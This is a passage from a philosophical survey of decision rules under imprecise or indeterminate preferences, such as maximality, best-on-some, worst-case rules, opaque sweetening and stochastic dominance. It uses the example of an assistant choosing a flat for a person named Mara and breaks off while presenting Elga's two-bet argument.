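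An option passes maximality if, for each rival, at least one interpretation ranks the option at least as high as that rival. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) explain in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* that comparing options this way keeps completeness but gives up transitivity, whereas requiring every interpretation to agree does the reverse. For example, X is at least as good as Y on some interpretation, and Y is at least as good as X+ on some interpretation, but X is worse than X+ on all of them. The lack of transitivity does no harm in a single choice, but it can when the assistant has to make several.

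### Best on some interpretation

The best-on-some rule is stricter than maximality. It permits an option if and only if at least one admissible interpretation ranks it at least as high as every rival, whereas maximality allows a different interpretation for each rival. Isaac Levi called options that pass the best-on-some test E-admissible. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Brian Weatherson judged the earlier proposals for this kind of choice incoherent and offered a more modest one, known as Caprice because it lets you act on whichever admissible interpretation you like.

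X is best at weights above 0.5 and Y at weights below 0.5, so the rule permits both. It forbids Z, because at every weight either X or Y is worth at least 5.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends the rule by analogy with belief. He thinks we should never accept an option that is best on none of the interpretations we still allow, just as we should never judge something true once we have ruled it out as impossible. An assistant who takes Z knows that, at every weight, Mara could have had a better flat.

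Levi also objects that maximality ignores how much better or worse the options are. In his example, you can make either of two bets on opposite outcomes, or not bet. If each bet wins 55 dollars or loses 45, at least one is better than not betting, whatever probabilities you use. If each bet wins 45 dollars or loses 55, not betting is best when the outcomes are about equally likely. Maximality permits not betting in both cases, because neither bet is better than not betting on every probability. With the flats, it likewise treats Z and the (6, 6) flat alike, although the (6, 6) flat is the best of the three at weights between 0.4 and 0.6 and Z is never best.

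Levi's example concerns probabilities, but *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* (2021) defends the rule for imprecise utilities as well. It argues that there is no reason to require anything stricter, as long as the description of each outcome already includes the risk the person took.

Bradley's main objection is that whether the rule permits an option can depend oddly on which other options are available. If only X and Z are available, the assistant may take Z, which is better at weights below 0.4. It may also take Z if only Y and Z are available, but not if all three are. Bradley compares this to a diner who would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, but must not have steak when all three are on the menu.

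Levi accepts the pattern and denies that it is a fault. For Levi, the assistant's choice of Z over X meant only that Z was best on some interpretation, not that it was the better flat for Mara. Once Y is added, Z is no longer best on any interpretation. This seems a good answer, since the assistant can explain what is now wrong with Z. Y is better than Z at every weight below 0.6, and X is better than Z at every weight above 0.4.

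The rule as stated can permit an option that there is no reason to take. Suppose a flat with scores of (4.5, 9.5) joins the list. It ties with Y at a weight of 0.1, where both are worth 9, and is better than Y at every other admissible weight. The rule still permits Y, because Y is tied for best at 0.1. Bradley therefore adds a condition that removes any option that is sometimes worse than a particular rival and never better than it. The same condition can be added to maximality.

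### May the assistant take a compromise?

If the assistant tosses a fair coin and takes X on heads and Y on tails, the expected value to Mara is half of 10w plus half of 10(1 − w), which is 5 at every weight. Z would give her 4 at every weight, so she determinately prefers the toss to Z. This supports forbidding Z, although doing so can look harsh because X is worth only 1 to her at one end of the range and Y only 2 at the other.

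If the assistant can choose by tossing a coin, even maximality forbids Z. Levi makes this point about his own example, where a mixture of the two bets is better than not betting. Peter Walley, who favours maximality, observed that it agrees with best-on-some whenever all such mixtures are available, provided the set of interpretations has no gaps. Levi replies that all mixtures are available only in exceptional cases, so it still matters which rule is right.

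If the (6, 6) flat replaces Z and every weight from 0.1 to 0.8 is admissible, both rules permit choosing that flat. But the evidence about Mara might instead leave only two possible weights, 0.1 if the roadworks misled her and 0.8 if the late trains did. Y is best at 0.1 and X is best at 0.8. The (6, 6) flat comes second at both weights, so best-on-some forbids it, while maximality permits it.

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, discusses a puzzle of this form and leaves it open. One could argue that an option that is wrong on every interpretation is simply wrong. But people facing ordinary uncertainty often have good reason to choose an option they know is not the best. If Mara had a settled weight, and the assistant thought 0.1 and 0.8 equally likely, the expected values would be 4.5 for X, 5.5 for Y and 6 for the compromise, so the assistant should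 take the compromise. Bales thinks hedging under indeterminacy will look reasonable to anyone who thinks indeterminacy is like uncertainty in this respect.

Some compromises are bad, however. In one of Bales's cases, Bertha, who cares only about herself, is about to enter the Cabinet, so it is indeterminate whether she will be the person who comes out. She can take 100 dollars now, have 1,000 dollars paid to the person who comes out, or take 50.01 dollars now and have the same amount paid to that person. If she is the person who comes out, splitting the money gets her two cents more than taking the 100 dollars. If she is not, it gets her almost 50 dollars less. Two cents is a poor return for such a loss, but maximality permits the split because neither of the other options is better on both interpretations.

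The coin test separates these cases. A gamble with a 10% chance of the later 1,000 dollars and a 90% chance of 100 dollars now is better for Bertha than the split on both interpretations, if we measure value in dollars as Bales does. No gamble over X and Y is better than the (6, 6) flat on every interpretation, because a gamble is worth at least 6 at a weight of 0.1 only if it gives X a probability of 3/8 or less, and at a weight of 0.8 only if that probability is 2/3 or more.

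So one could let the assistant take a compromise unless Mara determinately prefers some gamble among the other options to it. With a finite list of flats, this gives the same verdicts as best-on-some would if we added every mixture between 0.1 and 0.8, as Levi requires. Williams objected that the mixtures do not describe anyone Mara might be. That seems right, but they can still be useful for choosing on her behalf, because they pick out the compromises that no gamble improves on. This assumes that on each interpretation she values a gamble at its expected value.

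Bradley's case for maximality looks weaker for Z than for the (6, 6) flat. The assistant can name a coin toss between flats that is determinately better than Z, though Bradley is right that no single flat is.

### Breaking ties by the worst case

Best-on-some still leaves the assistant with both X and Y. Levi then allows the assistant to choose, from the options that pass, the one whose lowest value on any admissible interpretation is highest. X is worth as little as 1 to Mara and Y as little as 2, so the assistant takes Y. Z has a higher lowest value than either, but it has already failed the first test.

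Levi does not require this step, and he denies that it is pessimistic. It comes after the interpretations have narrowed the options as far as possible, and security is an additional value that a person may hold. Someone else might break the tie differently. Williams suggests that a choice that ignores the worst case could be reckless but still permissible. An assistant who breaks ties by security should therefore have some reason to think that Mara values it.

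Combining the two steps has a stranger effect than using best-on-some alone. Suppose only Y and Z are available. Each is best at some weights, so the tie-break applies, and the assistant takes Z because its worst case is 4 and Y's is 2. If X then becomes available, Z is no longer best at any weight, and Y has a better worst case than X, so the assistant switches to Y. Adding a flat that the assistant does not choose has changed its choice between the other two. Bradley compares this to a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and changes the order to steak.

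Levi accepts this switch too, as a result of choosing when the interpretations support no single ranking. The switch can be explained, because adding X disqualifies Z. But it is harder to accept than the change under best-on-some, where the assistant only lost a permission, because here the assistant must take Z from the shorter list and Y from the longer one.

### Choosing the best worst case outright

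Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that a person should choose the option with the best worst case, without Levi's first test. Under this rule, the assistant would take Z. It ranks the options in a single order, so adding or removing a flat never changes how the others compare.

The worst-case rule also fits how people behave in a well-known problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, described in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making* (Karge, 2021). An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability of drawing blue explains both choices. The worst-case rule does, because a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning and a bet on blue might have none, while a bet against red has a 2/3 chance and a bet against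 blue might have only 1/3.

This supports the rule less in Mara's case than in the urn's. The urn contains a definite number of blue balls, and a cautious person may want protection in case that number is low. Mara's weight is indeterminate, so it will never turn out to have been 0.1.

The rule has other problems, even for the urn. It judges each option only by its worst interpretation. A flat with scores of (8.5, 3.5) is worth 4 at a weight of 0.1 and more at every other admissible weight, reaching 7.5 at 0.8. Its worst case is the same as Z's, so the rule ranks them equally. The assistant could avoid this tie by first removing every option that is never better than some rival and sometimes worse, but that would not help with the next problem.

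Suppose a housing office will toss a fair coin. On heads Mara gets X, and on tails she gets whichever of Y and Z the assistant has named. The assistant's choice matters only on tails, and in a direct choice between Y and Z, Z would be better under the worst-case rule. Before the toss, though, naming Y gives Mara an expected value of 5 at every weight w, while naming Z gives her 5w + 2, which is 2.5 when w is 0.1. Under the same rule, the assistant should therefore name Y. The coin has nothing to do with how Mara feels about Y and Z, so it is hard to see why it should reverse the choice. Bradley raises the same objection with bets on a die and a coin.

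Bradley also considers a rule based on regret. For each option, the assistant finds the interpretation on which that option falls furthest short of the best one available, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. X can fall short by 8, Y by 6 and Z by 5, so the assistant takes Z. This rule deals well with the (10, 8.8) flat, which never falls short of Y by more than 0.08. But whether the assistant takes Z depends heavily on the other options available. It takes X when only X and Z are available, Y when only Y and Z are available, and Z when all three are available.

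### The problem of a common scale

The worst-case calculations compare Mara's value for a flat on one interpretation with her value for another flat on a different interpretation. Her preferences do not justify this comparison. As in the holiday example, rescaling a utility function does not change the preferences it describes, and each interpretation is a separate utility function that we can rescale on its own.

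We could measure everything in units of convenience by dividing each value by 1 − w, which makes Y worth 10 at every weight. Or we could divide by w and measure everything in units of quiet, which makes X worth 10 at every weight. Mara's preferences at each weight are the same on all three scales, but the worst cases differ.

| Scale | Worst case of X | Worst case of Y | Worst case of Z | Choice |
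|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 | 2 | 4 | Z |
| Units of convenience | 1.1 | 10 | 4.4 | Y |
| Units of quiet | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | X |

Any of the three flats can therefore win. Levi's tie-break has the same problem, since it selects Y on the first two scales and X on the third. So does the regret rule, because it compares shortfalls across interpretations. Maximality and best-on-some do not have this problem, because they use only the order of the options within each interpretation.

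Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) point out in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* that work on imprecise probabilities often avoids the difficulty by assuming a single, precise utility function. A pound then has the same value whichever probability you use. They instead allow many utility functions, and define a set of them that all give the worst alternative 0 and the best 1.

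For Mara, the result depends on which alternatives we include. If we include every possible flat with scores from 0 to 10, we get the original numbers divided by 10, and the worst-case rule chooses Z. If we include only X, Y and Z, all three have a worst case of 0, since X is the worst flat at a weight of 0.1, Y at 0.8 and Z at 0.5, so the rule doesn't favor any of them. Treating the wider range as the natural one would be a further assumption about how to compare the interpretations, and that assumption would determine which flat Mara gets.

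### Averages, midpoints and votes

An assistant who wants one answer could use the midpoint of the admissible weights, 0.45. X is then worth 4.5, Y 5.5 and Z 4, so the assistant chooses Y. This method always produces a ranking, never selects a dominated option, and ranks the (10, 8.8) flat well above Y. It would also be simple to build into software.

But the midpoint depends on how we describe Mara, even when the admissible interpretations stay the same. Her exchange rates run from 1/9 to 4, so their midpoint is about 2.06, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.67. At that weight X is worth 6.7 and Y is worth 3.3, so the assistant takes X.

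Even if one midpoint were clearly the natural one, using it would treat Mara's preferences as more precise than they are. At a weight of 0.45, choosing X over Y is a mistake, but if X's convenience score rose from 0 to 2, choosing Y would be the mistake. Nothing in Mara's attitudes puts a tipping point between those two scores. An assistant who concludes from the midpoint that Mara prefers Y commits the precision fallacy that Thoma describes.

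A more careful defender would say that 0.45 is only a device for choosing and does not describe Mara. This avoids the fallacy, but the assistant still has to explain why that device is better than the one that picks X. Bradley doubts that a reasonable way of combining the interpretations must exist when a person's attitudes conflict this much.

Bales offers a version that sums an option's value over all the interpretations, perhaps weighting some more than others. This version would stop Bertha from splitting her money. Bales acknowledges that anyone who adopts it must explain where the values come from and how they relate to ordinary utilities. The sum also has the common-scale problem, and choosing the weights raises the same questions as choosing a midpoint.

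Karge suggests counting votes instead. Each function in the set counts as one vote for the option it ranks highest, and the option with the most votes wins. This doesn't require putting the functions on a common scale, but if there are infinitely many interpretations, the assistant still has to decide how to count them. Y wins if equal intervals of w get equal shares of the vote, but X wins if the votes are divided equally over intervals of the exchange rate.

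### When permissibility is itself indeterminate

All these rules assume that each flat is either permissible or not. Susanna Rinard rejects this in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), which applies supervaluation to the word "permissible". An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on some functions but not others, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

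So it is indeterminate whether the assistant may choose X, and the same goes for Y. Z is determinately impermissible because it is not best at any weight.

Rinard's view has the advantage of needing no principle beyond the usual one that the assistant ought to choose what Mara prefers. But the landlord still wants an answer by Friday, and "it is indeterminate whether you may take X" does not help the assistant give one.

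Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, examines this difficulty through the example of a party guest who, after some drinks, says something that is a borderline case of promising to vote for a candidate. The guest then learns that the other candidate has much better policies. The guest remembers every word, so there is nothing left to find out, but still has to vote. Williams wants a theory that gives such a person advice they can act on, and he thinks Rinard's verdict makes that need more pressing.

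Williams himself proposes that an agent may do anything that is not determinately impermissible. The assistant may then take X or Y but not Z, as under best-on-some. Williams argues for this by asking who could criticise the choice. If the assistant takes X, a critic who says that Y was the right flat has to assume that Mara's weight is below 0.5, when nothing settles whether it is. A critic who makes no assumption about her weight has no grounds for complaint. If the assistant takes Z, however, even that critic can object, because some better flat was available at every weight.

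Williams admits that such choices should make people uneasy. The assistant could just as easily have decided the other way, so even someone who comes to think that X was right must admit that the assistant chose it by an unreliable method. Williams thinks this is a fault in the chooser but not necessarily in the choice, just as an unreliable coffee machine can still make a great cup of coffee. The chooser's unreliability also explains why a good agent will take a determinately permissible option when there is one, although Williams's rule does not require it.

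Bales argues that both views go wrong over ties. He attributes to Williams a slightly stricter rule on which, if any options are determinately permissible, no others are permissible. In his example, Alice is about to enter the Cabinet. She can have the person who comes out paid $20,000, have that person paid $1, or have her brother Bob paid $100,000 while that person watches. Alice wants Bob to have money if she will be there to see it, and otherwise wants him to have none. She does not care how much money a stranger gets.

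If Alice is the person who comes out, paying Bob is best, followed by the 20,000 dollars and then the 1 dollar. If she is not, the 20,000 dollars and the 1 dollar are tied for best. So it is indeterminate whether choosing the 1 dollar is permissible. Williams's rule allows it, and on Rinard's view there is no fact about whether it is a reasonable choice. Bales thinks both answers are plainly wrong, since the 20,000 dollars is never worse and may be much better. Even a critic who is neutral between the interpretations can object to taking the 1 dollar by comparing the options on both.

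The same fix applies here as for Y and the (4.5, 9.5) flat. Bales proposes that determinately permissible options are always reasonable to choose, determinately impermissible ones never are, and indeterminate ones are reasonable unless some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. This amounts to best-on-some with Bradley's extra condition. For those who think hedging can be reasonable, he considers a rule like maximality, rejects it because of Bertha, and suggests the sum of values instead. So an assistant that treats permissibility as indeterminate still has to choose among the earlier rules.

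According to Bales, defenders of Rinard's view could say that there is no fact about which indeterminate options are reasonable, and that examples like Alice's show only which ones people find psychologically compelling. This is hard to believe about the 1 dollar. If an assistant had chosen it for Alice, she would have a good complaint, and she could make it without first deciding whether she had survived.

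## Gambles over options that cannot be ranked

So far, the assistant has known which flat Mara would get from each choice. Now suppose that a letting agency will toss a fair coin to decide whether she gets X or Y, and the assistant has to sign one of two contracts before the toss. Under the plain contract, Mara gets X on heads and Y on tails. Under the improved contract, she gets Y* on heads and X* on tails, where X* and Y* are the same flats at a lower rent. Mara values the rent reduction as much as one more point on both scores, so it adds 1 to the value of either flat at every weight.

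| Contract | Heads | Tails | Expected value at every w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | X | Y | 5 |
| Improved | Y* | X* | 6 |

The plain contract is the coin toss between X and Y that was earlier compared with Z, so it is worth 5 whatever w is. The improved contract offers the same two flats at the same odds, plus 1.

However the coin lands, though, Mara will not determinately prefer the flat she gets under the improved contract to the one the plain contract would have given her. If it lands heads, she gets Y* instead of X, and Y* is better only at weights below 0.55. If it lands tails, she gets X* instead of Y, and X* is better only at weights above 0.45. This leaves open whether the assistant may sign the plain contract.

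Caspar Hare raised this puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening, in *Take the sugar* (2010). In his version, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds prize A and which holds prize B. You have no preference between the prizes, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. You then see someone put a dollar in the right-hand box. The puzzle is whether you must take that box.

### The case for the improved contract

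Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) set it out and criticise it in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Under prospectism, you consider every way of completing your preferences that keeps the ones you already have, and represent each with a utility function. You may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of these functions. If Mara's weights are the completions, prospectism is the best-on-some rule applied to gambles. It forbids the plain contract because that contract is worth 1 less than the improved one at every weight. Maximality also forbids the plain contract if we compare the contracts by their expected values.

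You can reach the same answer without calculating expected values. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, start with two coin tosses. The first pays 4 dollars on heads and 2 on tails, and the second pays 1 dollar on heads and 3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but anyone who likes money should still choose the first, because it gives an even chance of 4 or 2 dollars rather than 3 or 1, and it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which sum.

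The general principle, stochastic dominance, is that you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of something you like at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives you a higher chance. Both contracts give Mara a one-in-two chance of something she likes at least as much as X, and a one-in-two chance of something she likes at least as much as Y. Only the improved contract gives her any chance of something she likes at least as much as X*. Ralf Bader argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that we should use this test even when some outcomes are not comparable.

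Hare also offers an argument from reasons. The dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and you know of nothing that favours the other one, since either box might hold either prize. Bales and colleagues reply that reasons can't always be considered separately. A suit might be worth far more to you alongside a voucher for casual clothes than alongside a voucher for more suits, so you can't evaluate a gamble by listing the chances of getting each item. That is a good reply to the argument from reasons, but it doesn't affect the calculation for Mara, because her formula assigns a value to each whole flat and the rent reduction adds the same amount to both.

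### The case for being allowed to refuse

The opposing view relies on your already knowing that if you looked inside Hare's boxes, you would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed. It seems odd to require you to have a preference now, when you know that learning the facts would remove it.

Bales and colleagues turn this into a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that you may choose an option if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Francis and Gustafsson discuss a version about preferences, which they call statewise maximality. It says that if, in every possible state of the world, it is rationally permissible not to prefer one gamble's outcome to another's, then it is rationally permissible not to prefer the first gamble to the second. Despite its name, this principle conflicts with maximality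 as applied to expected values, because it compares the outcomes separately for each result of the coin flip.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a deeper reason for a similar principle. Suppose you have cash for either a meals programme or an arts programme, and the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a traveller a lift. Schoenfield thinks you may still drive west, because you are certain that neither direction will lead to a better result, even counting the lift. We calculate expected value to help us get things of value when we are uncertain. Schoenfield says a theory has "an expected-value fetish" if it requires you to drive east when you know that doing so will not bring a better result.

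Many people feel that you should help the traveller, but Schoenfield thinks we can explain this feeling without accepting that you are required to help. For instance, driving west might show bad character, or we might be thinking of ordinary cases where one of the two programmes could turn out to be better.

Bales and colleagues also object that prospectism is too sensitive to the odds. Suppose a die replaces the coin. The plain contract gives X on a six and Y otherwise, and the improved one gives Y* on a six and X* otherwise. The improved contract is better only at weights above 0.425, so prospectism permits either contract. They find it surprising that the theory requires you to take the sweetener at even odds but not at some other odds.

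The change makes sense because the plain contract now gives Mara five chances in six of the convenient flat, while the improved one gives her only one in six, so she has a reason to refuse the improvement if convenience matters a lot to her. The requirement still holds when the odds are slightly uneven. With Mara's limits on w, the improved contract is better at every weight as long as the chance of heads is between about 44% and 58%.

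### Should you defer to a lack of preference?

Francis and Gustafsson accept that you may defer to your better-informed self when you know it will prefer the outcome of one particular option, but they deny that you may always defer when you know it will have no preference.

Their example uses a single good and a slightly better version of it. One gamble gives the better version on heads and the ordinary one on tails, and another does the reverse. Before the toss you should be indifferent between the gambles, even though you know you will prefer one result to the other once the coin has landed. So you can know in advance that your informed preferences will have a feature that your current preferences should not have.

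Deferring only to attitudes that settle what to do can still give the wrong answer. Suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or refuse to bet. You know that your informed self will think one of the bets better than refusing, but at bad enough odds you should still refuse. Defenders of deference therefore need to explain why a lack of preference, in particular, should carry over from the informed self to the uninformed one.

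Schoenfield's appeal to what we ultimately care about might provide that explanation. We could count a state of the world in favour of a gamble when its outcome there is better, and treat the state as neutral when we have no preference. Francis and Gustafsson show where this leads with three gambles, each of whose columns has a one-in-three chance. In terms of the flats, they are:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
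|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | X* | Y | X |
| G2 | X | X* | Y |
| G3 | Y | X | X* |

G1 is better than G2 in state 1, and Mara has no determinate preference between their outcomes in the other two states. If the unranked states are treated as neutral, she prefers G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, she prefers G2 to G3 because of state 2 and G3 to G1 because of state 3, so her preferences are circular. But all three gambles offer the same three flats at the same odds, so they are worth the same at every weight.

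The circle refutes a principle stronger than Competitiveness, one that requires you to prefer a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse. Competitiveness only permits you to choose such a gamble, so the circle does not refute it directly. But the circle does refute the most natural explanation of why Competitiveness would be true. Two outcomes that Mara cannot rank may still differ greatly in quiet and convenience, and those differences should count when we assess the whole gamble.

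Hare also considered deferentialism, a theory that respects Competitiveness and lets you use a different utility function in each state. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, points out that this permits strange refusals. Suppose a coin toss would add 7 units of quiet to Mara's flat on heads and remove 1 unit on tails. The assistant could give quiet a weight of 0.1 on heads and 0.8 on tails, count the gain as 0.7 and the loss as 0.8, and turn the toss down. Yet only quiet is at stake, and the toss is a good one whenever the same weight is used for both outcomes.

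### An argument from swapping the sides of the coin

Francis and Gustafsson also give a positive argument for stochastic dominance. Someone is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if they do not care which side of a fair coin brings which. If Mara is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, the plain contract is as good for her as one that gives Y on heads and X on tails. The improved contract is better than this swapped version whichever way the coin lands, so it is also better than the plain contract.

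Someone who accepts Competitiveness will deny that she has to be coin-flip indifferent between flats she can't rank. To show that she has to be, we can introduce V, an awful flat that scores 0 for both quiet and convenience. X and Y are each at least as good as V in every respect, so comparing either with V involves no conflict between quiet and convenience. It is therefore hard to see why she should care which side of a coin brings X and which brings V. The next step uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

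| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | V |
| 2 | V | Y | X |
| 3 | Y | V | X |
| 4 | Y | X | V |

Gamble 2 is gamble 1 with X and V swapped. Under the sure-thing principle, we can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. We can therefore ignore state 2, and Mara should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 2. Gamble 3 then swaps V and Y, and gamble 4 swaps V and X again. If indifference is transitive, she should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so we can ignore that state as well. Each gamble then leaves an even chance of X or Y, with the two flats in opposite states, so she should be coin-flip indifferent between X and Y.

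Francis and Gustafsson respond to the objection that the claim about V assumes most of the conclusion. They answer that the doubts about stochastic dominance came from outcomes nobody could rank, and the comparisons with V include no such outcomes. Someone who denies the claim even in those comparisons would have to give up almost all reasoning from probabilities. The argument depends on the sure-thing principle and transitivity, and some philosophers reject each of these. But both seem safer to accept than the claim that Mara may turn down a better chance of everything she wants.

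### What remains of the opposing view

Doody thinks both sides have relied on contentious principles, and derives a conflict from weaker ones. One is that if an option is never worse than a second and will probably be better, then surely you are not required to prefer the second.

To see the conflict in the flats example, suppose the agency charges a fee that cuts the improvement from 1 to 0.9. The assistant can pay the fee or roll a die. If the die lands on one, Mara gets the plain contract. Otherwise, she gets the improved contract without the fee. Rolling gives her a better outcome than paying five times in six. In the remaining case, she has no determinate preference between the two outcomes. But paying is worth 5.9 at every weight, and rolling is worth only about 5.83, so prospectism requires the assistant to pay.

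Doody shows that other plausible principles lead to the same requirement. Suppose one button moves a holiday voucher from the tails side of a coin to the heads side, and another moves a different voucher from heads to tails. You should be indifferent about pressing each button, because it changes only which coin result gets you the voucher, not the voucher's value. Pressing both swaps the two holidays. You should therefore be indifferent to the swap, by transitivity, even though nobody has compared the holidays. A longer argument of this kind shows that you should prefer paying to rolling.

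Doody thinks the most promising ways out are to reject either transitivity or the principle about options that are never worse and probably better. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* treats the case as evidence against prospectism, because the theory gives no weight to knowing that one option will probably turn out better. Rejecting transitivity also has a drawback, since it allows money pumps that *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues are more serious than those that incomplete preferences already allow.

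If Mara's preferences are indeterminate, however, then on every admissible weight, some result of rolling the die leaves her worse off than paying would have. At a weight of 0.8, for example, if the die shows one and the coin lands tails, she gets a flat worth 2, when paying would have got her one worth 8.9. No result leaves her determinately worse off, but that supports rolling much less than "never worse" would.

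### Preferring a gamble but none of its prizes

Francis and Gustafsson describe a job offer with two options. One is a certain package of $160,000 a year with 35 days' leave. The other is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the certain package is better on both counts. If you value both money and leave linearly, you should presumably prefer the certain package. But you might not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible packages on its own.

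This violates a principle called negative dominance, on which you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer at least one of its possible outcomes to at least one outcome of the other. (A certain package counts as a gamble with one outcome.)

To see how the violation arises, let d be the dollar value of a day's leave to you. The package with 55 days is better than the certain one if d is above 3,000, and the package with 5 days is better if d is below about 1,333. If your attitudes allow values of d in both ranges, neither comparison is determinate. But the certain package is better than the gamble by 10,000 + 5d dollars, which is positive for every admissible d.

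The coin test that counted against flat Z violates negative dominance in the same way. Mara determinately prefers a toss between X and Y to Z, although she does not determinately prefer either flat to Z. Anyone who applies negative dominance to determinate preferences has to give up that test.

Lederman takes the principle more seriously than Francis and Gustafsson do. Imagine a collector who values marbles and matchsticks linearly, has no special liking for risk, and often cannot rank one trade against another. The collector is offered a coin-toss game that gives 4 matchsticks and takes 2 marbles on heads, and gives 4 marbles and takes 2 matchsticks on tails. The collector does not prefer either result to keeping what they have. Lederman finds it bizarre that someone could be unable to rank the three outcomes, yet clearly prefer a coin toss between two of them to the third.

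There is nevertheless a strong argument for playing:

1. A four-way lottery that adds or removes 4 matchsticks, or adds or removes 4 marbles, at equal odds, should be exactly as good as not playing.
2. Improve two of its losing results by adding 4 marbles whenever the collector loses 4 matchsticks, and 4 matchsticks whenever the collector loses 4 marbles. The lottery is now better than not playing.
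3. Two of the four results now give 4 marbles, with either no change in matchsticks or a loss of 4. Together they are as good as a certain gain of 4 marbles and loss of 2 matchsticks. The other two results combine in the same way into a gain of 4 matchsticks and a loss of 2 marbles.
4. The improved lottery is therefore as good as the original game, so the collector should prefer the game to not playing.

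Step 3 assumes only that the collector values a lottery over a single good at its average. Steps 1 and 4 also use independence, the standard principle that replacing part of a gamble with something equally good doesn't change the value of the whole. So if such preferences are rational, one has to reject independence, negative dominance, or the assumption about lotteries over a single good. Lederman does not choose between independence and negative dominance.

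Accepting the improved contract does not settle this puzzle. If you swap the sides of the coin in the plain contract, the improved contract is better than it on both sides. But however you swap the sides in the collector's game, neither side is better than not playing. Lederman proves that stochastic dominance and negative dominance are compatible, so you could require the assistant to sign the improved contract and still doubt the coin test against Z.

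Competitiveness does worse. Suppose one gamble adds or removes 4 matchsticks at even odds, and another removes 2 marbles on heads and adds 4 on tails. On average, the first gains nothing and the second gains one marble. If the collector cannot rank the two gambles' results under either heads or tails, Competitiveness permits taking the first, even though each gamble involves only one kind of good and is easy to value alone.

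### When the gap comes from several utility functions

These puzzles are easier to solve for Mara because each of her admissible interpretations is a complete utility function. We only need to assume, as before, that she values a gamble at its expected value on each interpretation. The improved contract is then determinately better for her, even though, whichever way the coin lands, its outcome is not determinately better than the plain contract's.

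This resembles the statement that Mara prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent, which is true at every weight although no single part of it is true at every weight. At every weight, the improved contract is better for her on at least one side of the coin, but which side depends on the weight. At 0.8 she loses 5 on heads and gains 7 on tails, while at 0.1 she gains 9 on heads and loses 7 on tails. Lederman suggests a similar explanation of why someone might have to prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes, and thinks that caring about what is determinately better "just doesn't seem so bad".

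Schoenfield doubts that replacing parity with indeterminacy helps, because it is hard to see how it can be determinate that you must take one option when you are certain that neither will be determinately better. But Schoenfield's principle applies when you are certain that neither option will be better, and Mara's assistant is not certain of that on any interpretation. At a weight of 0.8, for example, the improved contract has an even chance of turning out better. Adding "determinately" produces a different principle, which ignores how much Mara gains or loses on each interpretation.

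If her flats are strictly incomparable, Schoenfield's principle does apply, and refusing the improvement is easier to defend. Anyone who defends refusing it then has to answer the argument from swapping the sides of the coin instead.

In the job offer example, the best-on-some rule surprisingly lets an assistant choose any of the three packages but not toss a coin between the two extreme ones. The certain package is best when d, the value of a day's leave, is between about 1,333 and 3,000 dollars. One extreme package is best below that range and the other is best above it. Each package is therefore best at some d, but the toss never is, because the certain package is better than the toss at every d.

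### What Mara would say after the toss

The assistant might still want to sign the plain contract because Mara will have no preference after the coin toss. If she sees heads, she will say that she cannot choose between X and Y*. If she sees tails, she will say the same about Y and X*. Relying on what she would say with all the facts seems respectful.

But "no preference" leaves out how much is at stake on each interpretation, which the assistant needs to know before the toss. We can apply Williams's test by asking who could criticise the choice. A critic who takes no view about Mara's weight can object to the plain contract, because the assistant turned down something worth 1 more to Mara at every weight. The assistant may defer to her informed preferences if she would determinately prefer the same contract however the coin landed, but not if she would have no preference after either result.

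If the assistant can choose between the flats after the toss, it may take X instead of Y* on heads, since X is better at weights above 0.55. On tails, it may take Y instead of X*, since Y is better at weights below 0.45. But an assistant that plans to do both has in effect chosen the plain contract, which it would have had to refuse before the toss. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, raises a related worry about prospectism when choices come in a series.

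## How permissible choices add up to a sure loss

Even without a coin toss, an assistant can make two ordinary choices in a row that add up to a plan it would have refused as a whole. This can happen even when it knows exactly what each choice will bring. The best-known argument for this is about belief, but almost the same numbers apply to Mara's case.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, starts with evidence that seems too thin for a precise probability. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that no single number is the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and that your confidence should cover a range, say from 10% to 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has such a range.

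Let H be any claim for which you have that range of confidence. Someone offers you two bets on H, one straight after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

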